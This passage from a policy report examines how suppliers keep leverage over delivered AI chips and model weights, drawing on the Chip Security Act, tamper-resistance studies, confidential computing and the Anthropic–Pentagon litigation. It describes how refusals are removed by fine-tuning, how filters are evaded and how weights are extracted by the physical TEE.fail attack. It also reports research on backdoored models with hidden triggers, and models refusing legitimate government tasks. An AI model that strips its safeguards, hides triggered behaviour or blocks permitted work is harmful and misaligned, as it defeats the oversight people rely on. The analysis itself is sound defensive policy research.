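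### The Chip Security Act and chips already delivered

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Legis1, a legislation-tracking site. As drafted, it would let companies verify the chips' location through inspections, their own attestations or timed signals from the chips. It would not require an off-switch, although the Senate version includes a later phase of stronger protections, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

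The bill is close to becoming law but has not passed. Congressional leaders agreed to add it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress was expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

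The bill would do little about chips that are already abroad. The House version requires the security features before export and gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue the first requirements. The Senate version also covers chips about to be re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it could apply to an older chip if its owner lawfully sold it. It would not cover chips that stay where they are, and smugglers would ignore it.

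Nvidia can reach some of these chips without a new law because Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on machines already in use. Petrie thought a licensing update could reach them too. The US government might compel owners to install the update or, if that proved impossible, make installing it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. Nvidia could also make it a condition of the warranty. Attestation would then confirm that the owner had installed the update and could not go back to the old firmware.

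A supplier could in this way use its control over the next shipment, a form of leverage that will soon shrink, to gain leverage that lasts as long as the chips do. It would have to act while the recipient still wanted more chips, because an owner that has finished buying can refuse the update. So can anyone holding smuggled chips, or H200s in China that Beijing does not want the United States to monitor.

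As a growing operator buys new chips, those without the required features will gradually become a smaller share of its fleet. If it doubles its number of chips every year and every new one has the features, the old ones will make up a quarter of the fleet after two years. An operator that cannot buy new chips will still be running the old ones.

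## Which safeguards survive the handover of model weights?

A recipient of model weights needs only one readable copy to use them without restriction, because it can make more from that one, whereas the owner of a locked data centre has to unlock thousands of chips. A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The conditions a supplier can enforce therefore depend mainly on whether the recipient ever holds a readable copy.

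### Four forms of access

With a public release, such as Meta's Llama models, the supplier posts the weights for anyone to download and keeps only its legal rights. A licensed copy goes to a named customer, which signs a contract and runs the model on its own machines. A sealed copy is also stored on the customer's machines, but the supplier encrypts it so that only approved hardware can run it. With hosted access, the supplier keeps the weights and sells only the model's outputs.

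Licensed model weights can quickly become public. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral was leaked by an employee of one of its early customers. That copy carried a watermark, which can help a supplier trace a leak but can't reverse it.

| Safeguard | Public release | Licensed copy | Sealed copy | Hosted access |
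|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Any user can remove them | The customer can remove them | Protected from changes while the seal holds | Protected from changes, and the supplier can improve them |
| Separate filters | Optional | Required only by contract | Run inside the seal | Run on the supplier's servers |
| Logging | Up to each user | The customer keeps the logs | Possible if the customer lets logs out | The supplier keeps the logs |
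| Account suspension | Impossible | Stops new versions only | Takes effect when the current key expires | Takes effect at once |
| Security updates | Voluntary | Voluntary | The supplier can require them for the next key | The supplier installs them |
| Legal terms | Bind users a court can find and reach | Bind a known customer | Bind a known customer, with a technical lock | Bind a known customer, and the supplier can cut it off |

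### Filters, logs and suspensions

A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the forbidden ones. Meta publishes filters for people who run Llama, but anyone with readable weights can run the model without them, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A customer with a licensed copy may have promised to keep the filter on, but the supplier would have to audit the customer's servers to check that it is on.

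Users have found easy ways past hosted filters too, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But a company hosting its own model can see the attempts, improve the filter for everyone the same day and close the accounts responsible.

Logs raise *p*, the chance that the supplier detects a breach. A hosted service can record every request, but a customer with a readable copy decides what to record and can delete the logs. Software inside a sealed copy could keep its own logs, but the customer might still refuse to let them leave the building, especially on an isolated government network like the classified ones where Anthropic's Claude has run.

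### Can refusals resist fine-tuning?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Until 2024, most such safeguards failed after a few fine-tuning steps, each a single small adjustment to the weights.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model to make the simulated attack less effective, while also training it to keep its general abilities. The team tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that its safeguards could withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assumed that no attacker would use a large fraction of the computing power originally used to train the model, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards.

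Researchers who retested the result criticised it. Qi (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that such defences are very hard to evaluate and can easily look more durable than they are. An attack that fails with one choice of settings may succeed with another, so a defence that passes its developers' tests may fail other people's. A later review found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of steps, but the best defence lasted only several hundred when outsiders tested it.

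The broadest test so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with public weights and searched for the most effective settings each time. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR. *TamperBench* scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score of at least 0.74. The version with TAR did somewhat better than the same model without it, at about 0.76 against 0.88. However, it was much less useful even before any attack, scoring only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

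Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests at 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues also found that customers can weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model for harmless work. A supplier should therefore assume that refusals will not restrict a recipient that can alter the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

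A model that has learned to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous subjects at all. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text from an enormous collection. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from that collection before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). A keyword search flagged documents with at least two terms linked to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second program to check flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computing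 used for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about this biology, with no visible loss of other abilities. On one form of the test, they did little better than random guessing. They still lagged after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, which is useful for a supplier whose honest customers want to adapt the model.

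The filtered models could still use the missing information if a user supplied it with the question. An additional defence reduced this problem, but nothing the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that reversing the safeguard with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about ten hours on a single H200 and cost less than $100, assuming the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

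In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering considerably stronger by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams. It did about as well as an unfiltered model in most other subjects, though slightly worse in biology.

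Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to data filtering. They filtered out medical documents, then periodically used some of them during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model took 20 times as much medical fine-tuning with suppression as with filtering alone.

The absolute amounts are much less reassuring. Matching the unfiltered model took about 2.1 million tokens of medical text, roughly twenty books' worth, compared with one book's worth after filtering alone. At all four model sizes Glarou and Jaggi tested, the fine-tuning text was less than 0.02% of the amount used in pretraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more fine-tuning, but the two experiments are hard to compare. O'Brien's team tested answers to biology questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well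 a model predicted medical text and chose the fastest attack for each model.

Filtering seems to reduce larger models' knowledge of the filtered subject more, because they would otherwise have learned more about it. Whether filtering is also harder to undo in larger models is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that the text needed to reverse it shrank as a share of pretraining as their models grew. Maiwald and colleagues, however, found that the cost of reversal rose with size in protein models trained without viral proteins, though it was only $47 to $79 even for their largest model.

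A supplier may also want to sell the sensitive ability to only some customers. Training a separate filtered model for each group would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which steers what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate small module. The supplier can delete a module before handing over the weights and keep it for hosted customers.

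In a test with four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, one GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the compute to train. It also performed better than filtered models when half the training data had no subject labels, which is common in real collections. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. They tried to restore the deleted abilities with only about half a million tokens per subject, and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly succeed. Separation may also be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

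These methods are most effective against people who lack the right documents or skills. A state weapons laboratory has both, and a cost of $100 would not deter it. The methods also help enforce only conditions about what a model can do. Data filtering cannot enforce a customer's promise not to serve a banned user, for example, because that user may want the model for ordinary programming or translation.

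### Sealed copies

A supplier that wants to put a model in a customer's building without handing over readable weights can use confidential computing. This technology runs a program inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot look into. Intel and AMD build it into server processors, and Nvidia has offered it in AI chips since the H100. A delivery would work like this:

1. The supplier encrypts the weights and sends the file, which is useless without the key.
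2. The customer's server sets up the protected area and loads the supplier's software, including any filters.
3. The server sends the supplier a signed attestation report on its chips and software.
4. If everything in the report is on the approved list, the supplier's key server releases the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

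If the customer switches off the filter or loads different software, the report changes and no key arrives. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its Gemini models in their own data centres with this kind of protection, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The supplier's power depends on who controls the keys. If the supplier does, it can make them expire, as with software keys and chip licences. With 30-day keys, a customer that breaks its promise loses the model within 30 days of the supplier's decision to stop renewing them. A customer that fears a cut-off will ask for keys that last longer, or for a neutral third party to issue them. If the customer controls the keys, it can approve whatever software it likes, and the sealed copy gives the supplier little more protection than a licensed one.

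Intel, AMD and Nvidia hold another set of keys, which they use to certify the chips that sign the reports. Both sides have to trust these companies and, to some extent, the governments that could pressure them. In return, the customer can use the same reports to confirm that the supplier's software is the agreed version and has no hidden function for sending data out.

Hardware protection for model weights is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, which the customer always has. In October 2025 academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. It extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and made it possible to forge attestation reports, including for servers with Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD said they had not designed the technology to stop physical attacks of this kind.

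A flaw like this would harm a model supplier more than a chip supplier, because someone who fools a key server once gains the weights and can run them on any suitable hardware without filters or expiry dates. In the leverage formula, a seal brings *r*, the share of delivered value that the supplier can disable, close to one. A single extraction permanently reduces *r* to zero for that version of the model. The supplier can fix the flaw before it sends the next version, but only if it knows about it.

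Sealed copies therefore suit customers that would lose a lot if someone caught them tampering. For others, the supplier could insist that its own staff or a trusted cloud company guard the servers, which makes the arrangement more like hosted access.

### What a licence can do

Meta releases Llama's weights publicly under a licence with a policy that forbids military use, espionage and other activities. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the weights, but Meta has no way to check that they have.

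In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Reuters could not establish whether the army was using it. Meta said that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but played down the importance of a single outdated model. There is no public sign that Meta took legal action, and it is hard to see what a lawsuit could have achieved, because the researchers were in China, some worked for the state, and they already had the weights.

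Meta learned of the breach because the researchers had published a paper. A military unit that published nothing would probably have escaped notice. Days after the report, Meta said it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. It could waive its ban on military use for American users much more easily than it could enforce the ban in China.

Another of Llama's terms is much easier to enforce. Any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs a separate licence. Such companies are few and easy to identify, and most have property that a court can reach.

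It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because a training process produces them, whereas programmers write ordinary software. If it does not, a supplier would have to rely mainly on contract. It could sue a customer that leaked a licensed copy, but it would have no contract with a stranger who downloaded the leaked file.

### The US control on weights

US law briefly treated some model weights much like advanced chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

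Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a law firm's summary, notes that the bureau wrote a separate rule to extend the control to some weights produced abroad. It adds that the bureau warned American cloud companies to be careful when a foreign company's US subsidiary trains an advanced model on their machines and then wants the weights.

The control exempted published weights and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. This was sensible, because a licence requirement achieves little when the recipient can download something better. But each stronger public release would have narrowed the control, and a developer could avoid it completely by publishing its weights.

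The government never tested the January 2025 control in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which ended the control in November, states that the rule "has never been enforced."

Dropping the January 2025 export control on model weights changed little in practice, since leading developers already guard their unpublished weights for commercial reasons. But the US government lost a possible way to enforce conditions, because it could have attached them to a licence for weights and treated a broken promise as an export violation. Now a foreign customer's promises about a licensed model are mostly a matter of contract, apart from general rules such as sanctions and the limits on helping foreign weapons programmes. The terms for H200 sales to China restrict who may receive models the buyer trains on those chips, but they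 don't cover American developers' models.

### The value of the next version

A supplier that has handed over readable weights can still withhold the next version. The old copy keeps working, so the recipient loses only the improvements in newer versions. That loss is zero at delivery, when the copy is as good as the newest model, and grows with each release the recipient misses.

A recipient that loses access to updates can switch to a model with public weights, which limits its loss. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that such models tended to trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues put the delay at "a few months". Neither figure is precise, and the gap varies by task, but the replacement would clearly be fairly recent.

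Suppose that each month of progress makes the best model worth 5 a year more to the recipient, and that public models are four months behind. A recipient that gets the newest model and then loses access to updates is 5 a year worse off after one month and 20 a year worse off after four. After that, the loss stays at 20 however far the supplier advances, because the recipient can switch to a public model. If the recipient thinks there is a one-in-four chance of punishment, as in the earlier worked example, the threat amounts to an expected loss of only 5 a year.

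Losing access to newer versions would matter more to a government that refused to run models from a rival country, or to a company whose competitors had the newest version. It would matter less to a recipient with a modest task. ChatBIT's developers, for example, used a version of Llama that was already about a year old.

Security updates give the supplier even less leverage. A customer will want patches that keep hackers out of its servers, but it can often get them elsewhere. It may not want an update that strengthens the model's refusals. When a developer discovers a new way past those refusals, it can fix its hosted model within days, but downloaded copies stay vulnerable unless users choose to replace them.

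### What hosted access gives away

Hosted access lets the supplier keep the weights, but a user can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. In a small blind comparison, the new model's answers won about as often as the OpenAI model's. That test used fairly simple instructions, and a copied model may do much worse on hard problems.

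Companies have since reported distillation on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A supplier can close an account to stop further collection, but it cannot take back the answers it has already sent.

Suppliers usually forbid customers to use a model's answers to train rival models. They can also limit each account's usage, check customers' identities and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures slow distillation, but a customer with a legitimate need for millions of answers can still save them and train its own model on them. It can then run that model without the supplier's filters, logs or permission.

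## What did the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute show about conditions after delivery?

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed two conditions that Anthropic had set on the use of its Claude models. The conditions barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. The lawsuits that followed put on public record what a model supplier can see and do after delivery.

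### How the two sides fell out

Most of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always contained the two prohibitions.

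In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on another military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a company should not constrain the armed forces more than the law does.

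On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus treating Claude as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department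 of War*.

Anthropic feared the penalty would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of the whole $200 million agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about dealing with it.

### What Anthropic could still control

The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors.

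Anthropic replied with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. A deployed model stays the same until somebody replaces it. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything.

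Judge Lin's order calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an official had used Claude to search Americans' phone records, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. In the leverage model, *p* was very low and *r* was zero.

The refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude remain in the model after delivery. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), notes that these built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. In 2025, for instance, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

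Refusals work without monitoring by the supplier, but they are poorly suited to enforcing conditions about purpose. A model can usually recognise a request for help with a nerve agent from its wording, but a request to match names with addresses looks much the same whether the people listed are foreign spies or American protesters.

Anthropic's remaining influence came from the new models and support that the Pentagon might still want. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than by patching it like ordinary software. It could decline to supply the new model or stop helping with the current one. Trump evidently thought this help mattered, because he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the phase-out.

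Anthropic regained a little leverage because government agencies soon wanted its next model, even though the old copies of Claude still worked. On 7 April it announced a programme to use the new model, Mythos, to defend computer systems. Around mid-April, after a preliminary ruling by Lin had suspended the government-wide ban, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

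The most serious version of the government's worry also concerns new models. In court, the government backed away from its claim about backdoors and argued that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why those tests would not be enough.

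The worry is still reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that a model can behave normally until it meets a trigger, and that standard safety training may fail to remove the hidden behaviour. But buyers face the same problem with any company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had not given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it. The law in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do this.

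The government's conduct counted against it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote "we are very close here". Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

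On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority relied on the restrictions built into Claude and on a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. According to Reuters, the majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

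The evidence about the overseas operation is thin. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in it. Lin found nothing in the government's record showing what the concern was, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either bar. A commander would have good reason not to want to depend on such a call.

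According to the evidence in the San Francisco case, however, a disagreement about the contract could not have changed how the deployed copy of Claude behaved. Its training might have led it to refuse a task, but it would have done so whether or not Anthropic approved of the operation.

The courts split partly because the two laws are worded differently, and "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". The difference in wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive.

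Judge Karen Henderson's dissent from the appeals court's decision dealt with whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The ruling could affect other suppliers that attach conditions to their technology. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. On that view, the leverage a supplier keeps after delivery is itself a reason to exclude that supplier. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the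 Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

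### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published a description of the contract and some extracts the next day. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the contract ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

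OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted, with a limit on weapons that depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. In return, it kept more technical control, at least on paper. It said the models would run only in the cloud and not on devices such as drones, that it would run and update its own safety filters, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has a better chance than Anthropic had of noticing a breach, and it can change its filters without waiting for the Pentagon to accept a new model.

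The published extracts do not show how much classified activity OpenAI's employees can see, or whether OpenAI could suspend the service during an operation, so it is unclear how much of this it could use in a dispute. Even if the model runs only in the cloud, an officer can pass a list of targets from it to a weapon elsewhere. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, but the filters would indeed have the same difficulty as trained refusals in detecting the purpose of an ordinary-looking request.

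The Pentagon's choice is hard to reconcile with its stated fear of outside control. It excluded Anthropic, which could not access its models after deployment, and signed with OpenAI, which said it would keep running and updating safeguards around its own. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or it may have cared most about who decides which uses are acceptable. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

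### What carries over to deals between states?

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic so severely because it is part of the government that regulates the company and influences many of its customers. A foreign ministry that bought Claude would have much less power over Anthropic, unless the company had staff or a subsidiary in that country, as SAP did in India. Suppliers that sell to their own governments therefore face a greater risk of retaliation on this scale.

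Anthropic could also go to court. It sued on 9 March and won its first injunction 17 days later. A supplier state with a complaint against another state usually has no court that can act so quickly, if it has one at all. But even in this domestic dispute, the courts did not enforce the conditions. Anthropic sued over its punishment, and neither ruling required the Pentagon to accept the two prohibitions in future contracts.

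A supplier's leverage depends partly on whether its competitors insist on the same conditions. The replacement fuel suppliers at Tarapur kept the original condition. OpenAI, by contrast, asked the Pentagon for limits on the same two uses as Anthropic but accepted looser ones, so the Pentagon had less to lose by rejecting Anthropic's terms. A state that buys AI would have a similar advantage if American and Chinese companies competed for its business on different conditions.

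The case does not show what happens after a breach, because there is no public evidence that the Pentagon violated either of Anthropic's restrictions before the talks failed. The two sides were disputing the terms of future use. It is also a single case, and political hostility may have mattered as much as the technology.

The technical evidence is the part of the dispute most likely to apply abroad. Anthropic defended itself by showing that it could not watch or switch off the Pentagon's copy. A foreign government would want the same assurance, and it would have a recent reason to ask for it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. A government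 that wants protection from such an order will ask for a static copy on its own machines. A supplier that agrees will have to rely on the contract and the recipient's interest in the next model to enforce its conditions.

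## How can a deal preserve leverage, and at what cost?

A supplier can keep most of its leverage by never completing the delivery, but many customers want chips or a model of their own because they fear losing access. A deal that preserves leverage therefore has to give customers a reason to accept it.

### Keeping hold of the technology

With hosted access, the supplier can stop serving a customer at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a leading model that several countries train together. The group could answer users' requests directly, or send the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which would fine-tune them and serve local users. Local copies could run more efficiently and respond faster. But if a licensed organisation broke its terms, the group could withhold little from it except the next model.

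American companies are well placed to offer hosting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that five of them owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, Tang and Tran point out that owning chips can be cheaper and more predictable than renting them under conditions that may change. If Washington lets customers buy good chips, they need hosted access less, and the United States loses some of the control that hosting gives it.

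A supplier can also have one of its own companies run a data centre in the customer's country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 encouraged this. The rule would have let approved American companies build data centres in most countries, but with no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies. That limit would have reduced what any single host government could seize.

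The operator of such a data centre can see who its customers are and close their accounts. But the host government could take over the building, and the chips would keep running unless they needed licences from abroad to operate. A local court could also order the operator to keep serving a customer, as an Indian court ordered SAP's subsidiary to do. And the operator may be reluctant to turn away a profitable customer that the US government distrusts.

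Under a lease, the supplier remains the legal owner and collects rent. AI companies already use leases among themselves. In 2025, the press reported a $20 billion plan for a separate company to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Elon Musk's xAI. If xAI stopped paying, an American court could order it to return the chips.

Legal ownership is worth much less when a foreign government sides with the recipient. In 2022, Western sanctions required foreign leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, which held more than 400 of their aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion. Russia passed a law that let the airlines register the planes in Russia, and most of the planes kept flying. The owners recovered some planes that were outside Russia and later received money from settlements and insurers.

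A lease can even make breaking a promise more tempting. Suppose a recipient leases chips for 14 a year over five years, and the chips are worth 100 to it. After the first year's payment, it still owes 56. If the supplier can neither repossess nor disable the chips, a recipient that breaks its promise can also stop paying and save the 56. A lease therefore preserves leverage only if a court will enforce it or the chips stop working without a licence.

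### Instalments and hostages

The diffusion rule would also have staged deliveries. A company in a country such as India could have applied for a larger allowance if it met strict security requirements. According to CSIS, the allowance would have reached the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. It would therefore have grown by 170,000 in 2026 but only 50,000 in 2027, leaving Washington with the least to withhold once the company had most of its chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone could test this arrangement.

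Most of the chips planned for Saudi Arabia have yet to be delivered. In November 2025 the state-backed company Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and the US government authorised up to 35,000 the same day, according to Hancock. If Humain still needs permission for the rest, the US government can withhold about 94% of the planned purchase. Officials could require an audit before each release, but an audit that only counts chips would not detect a banned customer using them remotely.

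*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that both sides could proceed in instalments. It discusses a joint AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which rival countries would raise their contributions gradually. Each could hold back its next increase if it doubted the project's safety or security.

A bond, unlike a series of instalments, still gives the supplier leverage after the last delivery. The recipient deposits money or property, which it forfeits if it breaks its promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such pledges hostages and examines how they support trade between parties that have made irreversible investments. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who might otherwise invent a breach to keep it.

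In the worked example, a recipient with all five tranches gains 60 from a breach and faces a one-in-four chance of punishment. If the supplier has nothing else to withhold or disable, the bond must be at least 240, which is almost half of what all the chips were worth to the recipient. If better detection raised *p* to 0.9, a bond of about 133 would be enough.

A neutral party can hold the money and decide who gets it. After the hostage crisis of 1979–81, Iran put $1 billion into an account at a Dutch bank, from which a tribunal in The Hague paid many claims by Americans. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but it stopped in the early 1990s. By then it had long since recovered much of the money the United States had frozen.

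A buyer's investments in the supplier's country could also preserve the supplier's leverage. In May 2025 the White House said the United Arab Emirates had agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Washington could freeze these assets in a dispute. But it also wants the investment, and it cited Emirati money as a reason for relaxing the chip rules in July 2026. The investments may therefore give the UAE more leverage over Washington than they give Washington over the UAE.

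Freezing assets does not always change a government's behaviour either. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman describes a much older case in which the holder overestimated a hostage's value. King Stephen of England took the son of John Marshal, a rebellious baron, to make sure John kept an agreement to surrender. John prepared for a siege instead and said he could father more sons, but Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

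### Agreement among suppliers

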